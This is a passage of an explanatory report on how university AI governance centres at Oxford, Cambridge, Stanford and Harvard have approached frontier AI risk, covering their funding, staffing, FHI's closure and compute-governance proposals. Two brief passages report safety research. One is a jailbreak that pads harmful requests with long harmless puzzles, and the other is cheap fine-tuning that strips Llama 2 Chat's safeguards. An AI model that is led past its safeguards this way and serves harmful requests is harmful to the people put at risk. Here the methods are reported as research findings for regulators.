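# Frontier AI Risk Research at University AI Governance Centres

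## What university AI governance centres are and what they studied before 2023

A university AI governance centre is a research unit that studies how governments, companies and citizens can guide how artificial intelligence is built and used. Well-known centres include the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which closed in 2024, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) at Stanford and the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society at Harvard. MIT and Princeton have groups that do similar work. Some centres are a few dozen people working in one place. HAI operates more like a foundation, giving out much of its research money as grants to professors in other departments.

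Harvard's centre dates from the 1990s and developed alongside internet law. Oxford's opened in 2005, Cambridge's in 2012 and Stanford's in 2019. When chatbots became widely used at the end of 2022, all four already had staff, donors and settled research priorities, which differed greatly between centres.

### Four terms

AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use AI, and also the study of them. Dafoe (2022), the political scientist who set up Oxford's programme on the subject, adds a normative sense in the handbook chapter *AI Governance*, which is the hope that these arrangements lead to good decisions. Much of AI governance happens outside legislation. For example, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind endorsed joint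 work on testing new models for dangers to security and society (UK government, 2023), although no statute required them to.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, whose abilities are often without precedent. GPT-4 was frontier AI when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but a new model of the same ability would not be today. The *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses a similar relative definition, which covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the best of the day and some narrow systems whose abilities could cause harm. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper, instead defines the term by danger, applying it to highly capable foundation models (large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks) when there is good reason to think they could pose severe risks to public safety.

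The two definitions can cover different models. The Bletchley wording always covers some models, even if they are harmless. Under the danger-based wording, the category could be empty, and a model can drop out of it once society's defences improve. More efficient algorithms, meanwhile, let developers reach dangerous abilities with less computing power. *Frontier AI Regulation* offered no definition precise enough for a binding rule. A centre that uses "frontier AI" in the danger-based sense has already accepted part of a view of AI risk that other centres dispute.

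Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on a very large scale, such as more than a million deaths. The usual example is a group that uses an AI model to help make a dangerous pathogen, then releases it. The Bletchley signatories wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and singled out biotechnology and cybersecurity, but did not say how much harm would count as catastrophic. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, still found substantial uncertainty about how much AI adds to the danger, because producing biological weapons involves practical obstacles that a chatbot does not remove.

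Existential risk is the possibility of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. A pathogen that killed ten million people would not qualify, because humanity would recover. Researchers worry that people could lose control of an AI system far more capable than they are, and that it would pursue goals incompatible with human survival. The Oxford institute used the term more broadly. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of the institute's long-serving researchers, extends it to the loss of humanity's long-term potential, so a tyranny nobody could ever overthrow would count even if everyone survived it.

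### Place, people and money

Where a centre sits within its university determines who approves its appointments and who handles its grants. FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. HAI draws on all seven of Stanford's schools, according to its *About* page. Berkman Klein is a research programme of Harvard Law School. At Cambridge, CSER is now part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, along with two centres that work only on AI.

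A poor fit between a centre and its host university can hinder the centre's work. Sandberg reports that one small grant took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it, and that the faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring starting in 2020. Sandberg warns that this account, which gives only one side, is not unbiased.

Centres employ both permanent academics and fixed-term researchers, whose prospects differ greatly. In the usual British arrangement, a personnel manager at Bristol University told Employee Benefits, a permanent senior academic leads a team of researchers on contracts of about three years. UCU's *Support for Research Staff 2023* (2024), a report by the university staff union, put the share of British research-only staff on fixed-term contracts at around two in three. The share was 88% of 4,810 staff at Oxford and 59%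 of 4,130 at Cambridge. The Cambridge figure may be low, since Times Higher Education reported that the union's local branch put it at 69% using internal data. Some universities also issue "open-ended" contracts with a date after which the job is at risk, and national statistics do not count these as fixed-term. All these figures cover whole universities, including laboratories, and nobody has published a comparable count for AI governance centres.

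Short contracts accompany soft money, meaning grants and gifts of limited duration rather than a university's permanent budget. Rich centres rely on soft money too. Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2022* (2023) reports income of $64.9 million for 2021–22, of which 88% was "gifts and other income" and about 3% was endowment payouts, the most dependable source. Stanford HAI's *HAI 2020 Annual Report* (2021) shows that two years earlier, gifts made up 84% of a total of $17.8 million.

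A professor whose salary comes from a department can lose a HAI grant, drop the project and keep working, but a researcher whose salary comes from the grant has to find another grant or another job. In its early years, FHI had three salaried researchers besides its director, and Sandberg recalls that they sometimes took on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". The reinsurance company Amlin later funded a project on the mathematical models that insurers share, and Sandberg calls that work useful but not a natural fit.

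Funding can also end suddenly. The philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency company FTX was briefly a major supporter of research on global catastrophes, until the company collapsed in late 2022. GCRI, a small American think tank in the same field, describes the episode in its *2022 Annual Report* (2022).

This money funds research, events, policy briefings and teaching. Between April and August 2022, CSER published seven papers, two preprints (papers made public before peer review) and a comment piece, and its researchers spoke at 13 workshops, conferences and talks (CSER, 2022). HAI directed more of its work at government. In 2021–22 its policy team issued five policy briefs, which condense research for officials, and held briefings in Washington for bodies including the National Science Foundation and the CIA. It also brought 26 congressional staff to campus for a three-day course. More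 than 7,000 people took part in HAI's educational programmes.

Such advice sometimes reaches important policy documents. A Canadian parliamentary committee used data from HAI's AI Index, a yearly statistical survey of the field, in its report on regulating facial recognition. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center advised an expert group at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. The group drafted AI principles that 42 countries adopted, but it is impossible to tell from the center's own annual report how much its advice shaped them.

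### The map in 2022

In 2022, only the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) among these centres had catastrophic and existential risk as their core subject, and CSER studied AI as one of several such risks. Dafoe had complained in his 2018 research agenda for FHI that scholarly attention to the AI revolution "remains negligible". By 2022 that was no longer quite fair, but there were still few specialists.

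Researchers were also leaving Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Dafoe's group, once its largest team, had left the university in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI, and a hiring freeze was shrinking the rest of the institute. FHI's list of its key papers includes work from those last years on AI systems that do not lie, the moral standing of digital minds, and the lessons of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Others at Oxford worked on more immediate questions. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had produced a much-quoted estimate that 47% of jobs might be at risk from automation, and the Oxford Internet Institute studied platforms and the ethics of data.

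CSER's mid-2022 report lists publications on ten subjects. Four concern AI: cooperation between machine-learning agents, the safety of machine learning in clinics, measures of AI performance, and military uses. The others include catastrophic climate change and huge volcanic eruptions. Press coverage focused on volcanoes, climate and the war in Ukraine. CSER's Cambridge neighbour, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, set out in 2016 to study AI "in both the short and long term" (*About the project*). The Leverhulme Centre's new grant in February 2022 was for a short-term concern, keeping existing inequalities of gender, class and race out of new technologies (C2D3, *Cambridge awarded €1.9m to stop AI undermining ‘core human values’*).

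The six teams that won the largest grants from Stanford's HAI in August 2022 proposed to build social values into social media algorithms, match immigrants to places where they would do well, improve risk scores for patients, reduce the energy that computing uses, teach machines to infer what happened from mixed evidence, and develop foundation models responsibly. None of the projects was about catastrophe, but the foundation-model project came close to what others would soon call frontier AI policy. Its researchers had proposed a review board to set norms for releasing such models, and they were asking whether many decisions based on one model would all go wrong in the same way.

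The Berkman Klein Center's *2018-2019 Annual Report* (2020) listed privacy violations, harmful speech, election interference and inclusive, ethical AI as the issues of the day. The Harvard centre continued to focus on these issues, and in the weeks around New Year 2023 it was advertising for a director of ethical technology research and welcoming a fellow in "responsible AI". The Belfer Center, Harvard's centre for science and international affairs, ran a technology programme in 2021 whose priorities included internet governance and scientific expertise in Congress. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy worked on privacy, platforms, fairness and the failings of predictive software. At MIT, economists and computer scientists studied automation and the cost of computing power.

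Timing partly explains the focus on present harms. Dafoe cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave broadly human-level AI an 8% chance of arriving within ten years and 22% within twenty. Scholars who accepted those odds could reasonably prefer to study harms already occurring in hospitals and hiring offices, where they could collect data. Dafoe thought the supposed conflict between AI ethics and work on extreme risks was often misplaced, and urged "scalable governance", meaning solutions to present problems that would also work for more serious ones. Stanford's proposed review board would fit that description.

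### What changed in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and tens of millions of people used it within months. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By November, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union had signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which they promised to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks.

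Governments had few people with the necessary expertise. When the chair of Britain's new AI taskforce arrived in June 2023, the responsible department employed one AI researcher, according to the *Fourth progress report* (2024) of the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the taskforce became. The companies had the knowledge but also a stake in the conclusions. The Frontier AI Taskforce wanted a neutral third party to test models so that firms would not be "marking their own homework". Professors had some of the expertise and were not selling models, though many had ties to the companies. Google, IBM and Wells Fargo were all corporate members of HAI.

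Within 11 weeks the taskforce had hired professors from Cambridge and Oxford, according to AISI's *First Progress Report*. After the summit the UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair an international scientific report with other academics. The US government also drew on academics, but on a smaller scale. Two Stanford professors, Fei-Fei Li and Rob Reich, met President Biden, and HAI developed AI training for federal employees with the White House.

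The UK government's list of attendees for the *AI Safety Summit* (2023) included Berkman Klein, which did not specialise in catastrophic risk, as well as the Centre for the Governance of AI. The centres now had the same models to study, and many of the same officials were asking them for advice, but they still responded differently. In Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2023* (2024), HAI's leaders presented their response to ChatGPT as a continuation of many years of earlier thinking. By February 2026, Berkman Klein was hosting a talk on tort law as a remedy for catastrophic AI risk.

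New evidence about the models, the habits of each discipline, the demands of an academic career, and the wishes of funders could all have influenced each centre's choice of research questions. Reliance on gifts and grants cannot fully explain these choices, since FHI and HAI were both funded largely this way and had almost no research questions in common. If money did influence them, the difference must come from who gave it and on what terms.

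## Oxford: the governance of frontier AI as a programme of its own

The leaders of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research centre at Oxford's Martin School, argue in *Frontier AI Governance* that the most capable AI systems need their own field of governance research. Frontier systems often have unprecedented abilities, so it is unusually hard to tell how dangerous they are. This gives developers especially strong reasons to assess the risks rigorously, and governments especially strong reasons to want to see what developers are building.

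Most safety regulation relies on precedent. Engineers who judge a new airliner can study the accident records of older ones. A model that can do something no earlier model could has no such record, and the people who know most about it work for the company that sells it. General standards for managing AI risk are of limited help. According to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, most of them address narrow systems and predate models that one company builds and many others adapt for their own purposes.

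The argument is weak at one step, because asking developers to rigorously measure a risk that nobody knows how to measure may produce only reassuring paperwork. Two of the initiative's leaders, Osborne and Barez (2026), come close to conceding this in *Expert Comment*, where they call for better tools for evaluating the safety of advanced AI. According to the Oxford Martin School's summary of the article, they argue that existing tools cannot settle whether AI is slipping out of human control, but that better ones offer a realistic way to rein in both the technology and the companies that own it. On this view, the field is needed because measurement is difficult.

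In early 2025 the initiative's researchers recommended that the international AI summits that began at Bletchley keep their focus on advanced AI, because no other forum dealt specifically with frontier systems. They proposed a second track for wider public-interest questions, according to the initiative's *AIGI Spring Newsletter* (2025).

### The Future of Humanity Institute and its closure

Much of this thinking began at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. Its first three years of funding came from James Martin, the technology entrepreneur whose gift also created the Martin School. FHI's early work was mostly on the ethics of human enhancement. Its focus shifted to AI after 2009, when one chapter of a book Bostrom was writing on existential risk grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014).

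FHI researchers then turned to the risk that companies and states might not build AI safely even if somebody worked out how. Three of them used a formal model of an AI race to show that competitors may choose speed over caution when the winner takes everything. The governance group that Allan Dafoe set up in 2017 studied China's AI capabilities and proposed a "windfall clause", a commitment by AI companies to share any enormous profits widely.

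Sandberg says the group left in 2021, as the Centre for the Governance of AI, to escape restrictions that the philosophy faculty's administrators had imposed. This is FHI's account, and the group may have had other reasons.

FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. By June 2022 the hiring freeze had shrunk it to its 2017 size. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

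Oxford has said little about why it closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Ough quotes the university's statement in full in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, an article based on interviews with former staff. In it, Oxford said that it regularly considers the best structures for research, that it decided to close FHI after doing so, and that researchers elsewhere in the university would probably continue the work. Bostrom told Ough that the reason the university gave was a lack of operational capacity to manage the institute.

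Sandberg's report has a section on FHI's failures. The institute put too little effort into university politics and never formed a stable relationship with its faculty. Its staff misjudged several times how other parts of Oxford would react to a message. They also kept an informal way of working that had suited a handful of people after the institute had grown to 40.

Others are harsher. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at FHI and became the founding executive director of its Cambridge counterpart CSER, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The offences Ough lists are small. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's system and travelled without risk assessments, and the faculty once had to pay the monthly charges on a guest's SIM card that nobody had cancelled. When FHI asked its biggest donor to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy,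 the move was poorly received. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's scheme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. His resignation letter, which reached the faculty, praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said Bostrom put his own research ahead of relations with the university.

In January 2023, Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he wrote that black people were "more stupid" than white people. The university suspended him, investigated, and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and thought the apology sincere. According to Bostrom, the university also said the email had nothing to do with the closure. The affair nevertheless left FHI without a director for months when its survival was already in doubt.

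None of this suggests that Oxford objected to the subject. The Global Priorities Institute, which also worked on big-picture questions in a more conventionally academic way than FHI, was still operating in the same faculty when Ough's article appeared in November 2024. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the philosophers valued papers in prestigious journals while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". An institute that is easy to work with can survive that kind of disagreement, but by most accounts FHI was not easy to work with.

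### What the new initiative does differently

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative was already hosting speakers in February 2024, two months before FHI closed. Its leaders are Robert Trager, a social scientist who specialises in international relations, and Maike Osborne, a professor of machine learning who co-wrote the much-quoted estimate of jobs at risk from automation. Toby Ord, who gave the eulogy at FHI's farewell, is now a senior researcher there.

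The initiative has some of FHI's people, and James Martin helped fund the creation of both. The main change is who controls appointments. Sandberg recalls that FHI found it nearly impossible to hire senior people from outside philosophy. The Martin School exists to bring disciplines together, and the two postdoctoral researchers who joined the initiative in autumn 2025 wrote their theses on random graphs and quantum networks, according to the *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025).

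The initiative's largest educational project is a doctoral programme in technical AI governance, which is technical research that serves governance, such as testing models or tracking computing power. The initiative launched the programme with Oxford's Department of Engineering Science in March 2025 and planned to support four to eight students a year. Seven started that autumn. A four-year grant from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), recorded in Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025), funds the programme. Open Philanthropy had also been FHI's most important funder.

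The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Studentship Structure* describes two ways for students to enter. Some propose their own project to the computer science or engineering department. Others join an existing doctoral training centre in autonomous systems, take a year of advanced technical courses, and are then paired with a governance project. Each student has one supervisor from computer science or engineering and another from governance, policy or law.

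The initiative ranked possible research problems by their value to governance before it recruited. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Why TAIG?* gives six priority subjects:

- governing computing infrastructure
- auditing models while protecting privacy
- evaluations and benchmarks
- technical standards
- information security
- interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, as an aid to evaluation

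A student working on auditing might look for a way to prove to a regulator which model a company is running without revealing the model. FHI had also funded doctoral students, starting in 2018, but they came from nearly every part of the university, including law and zoology, and had no comparable list of problems.

Some of the initiative's technical work affects what regulators can rely on. Earlier studies had suggested that models which reason at length before answering might be better at refusing dangerous requests. Researchers at the initiative found that attackers could also use this reasoning to get past the safeguards. When the researchers padded harmful requests with long passages of harmless puzzle-solving, four models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic complied at least 94% of the time. Regulators therefore could not have relied on longer reasoning as a safety feature in any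 of the four. These models were recent in 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

A field appears to be forming. The initiative's workshop on technical AI governance at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, received 80 submissions in 2025 and accepted 64 as posters. Marta Ziosi, who leads the initiative's work on best practices, helped draft the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

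The jobs are still insecure. In 2026 the TSG Lab, a research group with links to the programme, advertised a two-year postdoctoral post at the initiative. FHI had deliberately used two- or three-year contracts so that it could take chances on unusual people, and it offered an extension to only about 30% of them. If the initiative's money runs out, a doctoral student will still have a department and a recognised degree.

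### Open problems in managing the risk

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, published in April 2026, is the initiative's fullest account of what the field should study. Ziosi and 28 colleagues wrote it. A few of them work independently, and the rest come from Oxford, MIT, Stanford and a dozen other organisations. They do not all endorse everything in the paper.

The authors followed ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, in dividing the work into five stages. Planning sets how much risk is acceptable. Identification covers what could go wrong, and analysis estimates how likely and how severe it would be. Evaluation compares the result with the limit set during planning. If the risk is too high, mitigation must reduce it, and the assessment starts again. For each stage, the authors reviewed the literature, compared current practice with established standards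 and listed the open questions.

They also sorted the problems into three types: those where scientists have not agreed on an answer, those where the practices of AI companies clash with established risk management, and those where people broadly agree on what to do but few do it well. The distinction is useful because more experiments will not make companies follow a rule they already accept. For each problem, they name the people best placed to act, but they propose no solutions. They call the list illustrative and warn that a stage may have few problems listed only because nobody has studied it closely.

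One planning problem is deciding what level of risk to accept. In American aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Both rules limit the probability of harm, whereas AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra precautions. A company might set one at the point where a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Reaching that threshold shows that a disaster is possible, but its probability also depends on how many people would try, what equipment they could get and who is watching for them. Without that information, it is hard to decide how strong the precautions should be.

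Some developers assess how much risk a model adds compared with a baseline, but they choose different baselines, including their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk could rise gradually without anyone noticing. If each new model is allowed to be 5% riskier than the last one on the market, risk could rise by about 63% over ten releases even though every company passes its own test.

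Another problem is how outside assessors can check a developer's results while both sides protect their secrets. Assessors who can only send a model questions and read its answers tend to miss risks. To do better, they may need the training data or access to the model's internal workings, which a developer may refuse for fear of theft or leaks. The assessors also have secrets to protect. Researchers have proposed secure computing environments, encrypted tests and contracts, but the authors consider the problem largely unexplored.

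Access would not make the assessors independent. In many audits that companies called external, the developer chose and paid the assessor, decided what to examine and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Proposed remedies include pooled funding, rotating assessors from a regulator's list, and a legal right to publish critical findings. These remedies require no scientific breakthrough, but only someone with power over the companies could impose them, and a university centre does not have that power.

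Companies often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, and outsiders know much less about decisions on internal use than about public launches. Some researchers suspect that many firms have hardly any formal process for making these decisions. The initiative's case for government visibility is strongest for internal use, because a government that first learns of a model on launch day has missed the period when only its developer was using it.

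A developer can justify a release with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. Anthropic and Google DeepMind already use safety cases or something similar for certain risks. Engineers designed the method for mature technologies and mostly understood how those technologies could fail. A safety case for a frontier model could deal convincingly with every hazard it lists but omit one that nobody had thought of. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether the method suits frontier AI at all.

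Their review of mitigations excludes security. A separate project at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, also supported by a grant from Open Philanthropy, aims to recommend practical ways for governments and AI developers to work together on standards that protect advanced systems from theft, manipulation and abuse. Trager leads it with Brianna Rosen, a researcher at the school, and Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Progress on these standards would also help with outside assessment, because developers would have less reason to refuse access if they trusted the protections for their models.

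### Do the companies define the field?

A critic could say that a field built around "frontier" AI lets companies choose its subject. If frontier AI means the most capable current systems, then OpenAI, Google and Anthropic change what counts as frontier whenever they release a model. Their safety frameworks also focus on similar dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons and AI that speeds up AI research. A researcher who starts from those frameworks may never study the harm done by simpler systems, such as a crude scoring program that wrongly cuts off people's welfare benefits.

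Two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute have expressed a related unease. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, note that AI companies are warning of existential risks from their own technology, and argue that the public, which funds and fuels that technology, should demand more than promises of economic growth. They begin with what companies owe the public, whereas the initiative begins with what the systems can do. The two professors do not, however, object to the category of frontier AI.

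The initiative also works closely with the companies. A senior research scientist from Google DeepMind became a visiting fellow in 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all taken part in its workshops. *Open Problems* lists developers among those best placed to act on 28 of the 30 problems in its first four stages. The two exceptions are how to stop companies gaming regulatory categories and how to keep outside assessors independent.

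Still, none of the document's authors lists a frontier developer as an affiliation, and they criticise company frameworks for focusing more on what models can do than on how people use them. They also say that capability thresholds are a poor fit for harms to fundamental rights. One of them, Luise Eder, is writing an Oxford doctorate on how value judgements enter the emerging rules on AI risk. Other researchers at the initiative study unequal access to AI agents and how AI could destabilise finance.

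The category is also useful in practice. New abilities tend to appear first in the most capable models, and the EU already has rules for the most advanced ones, so officials need advice about them regardless of who coined the term. But the initiative's argument from lack of precedent cannot show that these models deserve more attention than the program in the welfare office. It gives a reason to think their risks are uncertain, but those risks may turn out to be small.

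## Cambridge: AI as one of several threats to humanity

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) start from catastrophes and work back to their causes, which include AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The case for studying them together is that one can make another worse, and that the same weak institutions leave people exposed to all of them.

Nuclear weapons illustrate the first point. S.M. Amadae, the political scientist who directs CSER, warned in the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* (May 2026) that leaders in a nuclear crisis may have only about 15 minutes to decide, and might default to AI systems, some of which tend to favour rapid escalation. This danger does not require a superintelligence, and an AI specialist might overlook it because the model involved is unremarkable. It is what Toby Ord calls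 an existential risk factor, which *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) defines as something that may not be an existential risk itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one.

According to Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2021), Shahar Avin of CSER and colleagues sort global catastrophes by the critical system under threat, how the harm spreads, and the failure to prevent or limit it. For instance, food supplies could collapse after a volcanic eruption, a nuclear war or a cyberattack on ports, and the same emergency stores would help in all three cases.

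However, stores would not protect people from an AI system they could no longer control. Ord estimates a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) over the coming century, one of the largest risks on his list. Anyone who accepts that estimate could reasonably want most of the researchers to work on AI. The case for studying a range of threats is stronger for disasters that most people would survive.

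### The centres and their shared institute

The other two centres in the Institute for Technology and Humanity have different aims from CSER's. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence studies the nature, ethics and impact of AI. The Centre for Human-Inspired AI works to advance the technology for people's benefit.

The institute is part of Cambridge's School of Arts and Humanities, alongside faculties such as classics, divinity and philosophy. This is an unusual place for research on pathogens and computer chips. When CSER recruited two lecturers in 2024, the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor* (2024) advert allowed for them to also report to a second faculty, depending on their discipline. It invited specialists in fields from AI and biotechnology to asteroids and diplomacy.

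CSER and the Leverhulme Centre run a joint programme called AI: Futures and Responsibility. Its researchers study how AI could have extreme or long-lasting effects, look for measures likely to help across many possible futures, and work with governments and companies to put those measures into practice. They have also studied neglected scenarios, such as malicious uses of AI, and developed foresight methods, according to CSER's *Research Associate in AI risk and foresight (Fixed Term)*.

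### New posts after 2023

After ChatGPT's release, CSER appointed Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University rather than an AI specialist, as its director. He had run a research programme on nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the interim director, stayed on to spend more time on AI governance and safety (CSER, 2023, *New CSER Director Prof Matthew Connelly*).

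Money from the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 open letter, let CSER offer its new director a five-year post, according to the institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023). Connelly started in July 2023, but by late 2024 was leaving to oversee AI initiatives at Columbia. *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), CSER's advertisement for a successor, offered much weaker terms, with one year at first and a permanent post only if a new master's degree succeeded.

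The director, Sonja Amadae, arrived from the University of Helsinki in March 2025. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's page *Sonja Amadae* lists nuclear war, climate change and AI's effect on people's ability to govern catastrophic risks among the director's research interests. AI had become a bigger subject at CSER, but the centre continued to work on other threats, and in May 2026 it launched a free textbook and course on nuclear weapons.

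The master's degree, an MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, is just as broad, covering AI, nuclear risks, pandemics and disasters, according to CSER's *Teaching Associate (Fixed Term)*. The university called it the world's first full-time postgraduate course in existential risk studies and planned to admit the first students in October 2025. A degree could give CSER a more secure place in the university than a series of grants would.

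So far it has not brought permanent lectureships. The two lecturers hired to lead the course got four-year contracts, and in 2026 the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience* advertised a further post, funded for an initial three years. At almost the same time, Cambridge's new Bennett School of Public Policy advertised two permanent posts at the same rank, according to the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Public Policy* (2026). The university was evidently willing to make permanent appointments in a young institution, at least in public policy.

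Researchers often get shorter contracts than lecturers. CSER's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)* post offered 12 months to study how AI might affect biosecurity, deliberately or accidentally. The topic fits CSER's purpose, but a year is not long for a biologist to learn AI policy and publish something useful.

People can also study frontier risks in Cambridge without joining the university. ERA's *Summer 2026 Fellowship* offered researchers and entrepreneurs ten fully funded weeks in the city, from July to September. The university's data science centre posted the notice on its website, but ERA did not name a university department as host or describe any legal tie to the university. The fellowship brings more people to Cambridge to work on frontier AI, but it is not evidence that the university's own centres have grown.

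### Governing AI through computing power

One of the most detailed proposals to involve the Cambridge centres is about computer chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that governments can regulate the most powerful AI more easily through the hardware it needs than through data or software. Four of the 19 authors were at Cambridge, including Haydn Belfield of the Leverhulme Centre and Avin of CSER. Five were at OpenAI, which had a stake in how governments regulate AI. The authors wrote on their own behalf and did not all agree with every claim.

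Developers make an AI model from data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone who gets hold of a dataset or an algorithm can copy it at almost no cost, and governments have little hope of recovering the copies. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Computing power is easier to control because it comes from chips, which are physical objects, and while one company is using a chip's full capacity, nobody else can use it.

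Chips are also hard to hide in the quantities that advanced AI requires. In early 2024 an AI supercomputer contained tens of thousands of them and could draw as much power as tens of thousands of American homes. Regulators can count chips and measure their speed, which they cannot do with a research team's talent. Very few companies make the most advanced chips, so a government that can influence those companies can influence who gets them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactured the large majority, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing the type used in data centres.

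Regulators usually concentrate on how products are sold and used. Sastry and colleagues think that waiting until an AI model is sold or used would be too late for the worst risks. Running one copy of a model takes far less computing power than training it, so thieves could run a stolen model on machines nobody is watching. Dangerous results, such as the design of a new pathogen, can also spread beyond the place where someone used the model.

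The authors describe 12 possible measures and disagree about which of them, if any, would be desirable. Four would help governments see who is building powerful systems:

- estimating what companies and countries can build from public information about their computing power
- making cloud companies and developers report very large training runs
- keeping an international register of AI chips, perhaps with a unique identifier on each one
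- checking what kind of work a data centre is doing without exposing its customers' data

Another four would change who gets computing power. Governments could subsidise beneficial projects, such as defences against cyberattacks, or reserve capacity for poorer countries. They could build a joint AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. They could also try to control the pace of AI development by buying most of the newest chips and releasing them gradually. The reserve's managers might review the evidence every six months and release only half of what buyers had ordered if AI were advancing too fast for society to adapt.

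The last four proposals would enforce rules, some of them through the chips. Manufacturers could limit how fast chips communicate, so that buyers could not link thousands of them into a supercomputer. A chip could carry a digital licence that a regulator renews, and slow down or stop working when the licence expires. A large training run could need the approval of several parties, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. Cloud companies could refuse service to developers who had not submitted a safety audit. The paper describes the technical forms of enforcement as "highly speculative".

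Reporting was the most practical of these ideas, and the United States had already tried it. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Regulating chips has serious limits, which the paper discusses at length. Better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the cost of reaching any given level of ability every year. As long as more computing power keeps producing better models, regulators can still watch the few companies at the frontier, but they will gradually become unable to track everyone who can match an older frontier model. The paper suggests using the most powerful chips to develop defences before dangerous abilities become cheap, in which case regulating chips would provide time to prepare.

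Some dangerous models may never need many chips. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth as much computing power to train as GPT-4. People can also alter a finished model cheaply. Researchers used $200 and a single chip to remove the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and change).

Other problems are political. Reports to a regulator could leak to rival companies or foreign spies. Officials with the power to switch off chips could abuse it. Countries cut off from supplies have a reason to smuggle chips and, in the longer run, to build a supply chain of their own, which would leave the original regulators with less influence. The authors would therefore:

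- exempt consumer hardware and small-scale computing
- use technology that protects privacy
- reserve controls for harms so large that nobody could pay compensation afterwards
- review the rules regularly
- write legal safeguards into every control

The exemption would cover nearly all chips, since by their estimate AI chips for data centres made up about one in 400,000 of those produced in 2022.

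The report offers some support for studying threats together. Biden's order set the reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on biological data, an exception that only someone who understood pathogens would have known to ask for. The report also borrows from nuclear arms control, where inspectors can confirm facts about a warhead without learning its secrets. But its authors worked for more than ten organisations in several countries, so the report shows that experts on different threats need to talk to each other, not that they need to belong to the same centre.

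### The dispute over method and membership

Bringing more disciplines together leaves open whose values determine what counts as a catastrophe. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, then at CSER, argued that one set of beliefs, the "techno-utopian approach" as they called it, had dominated existential risk research since its beginnings.

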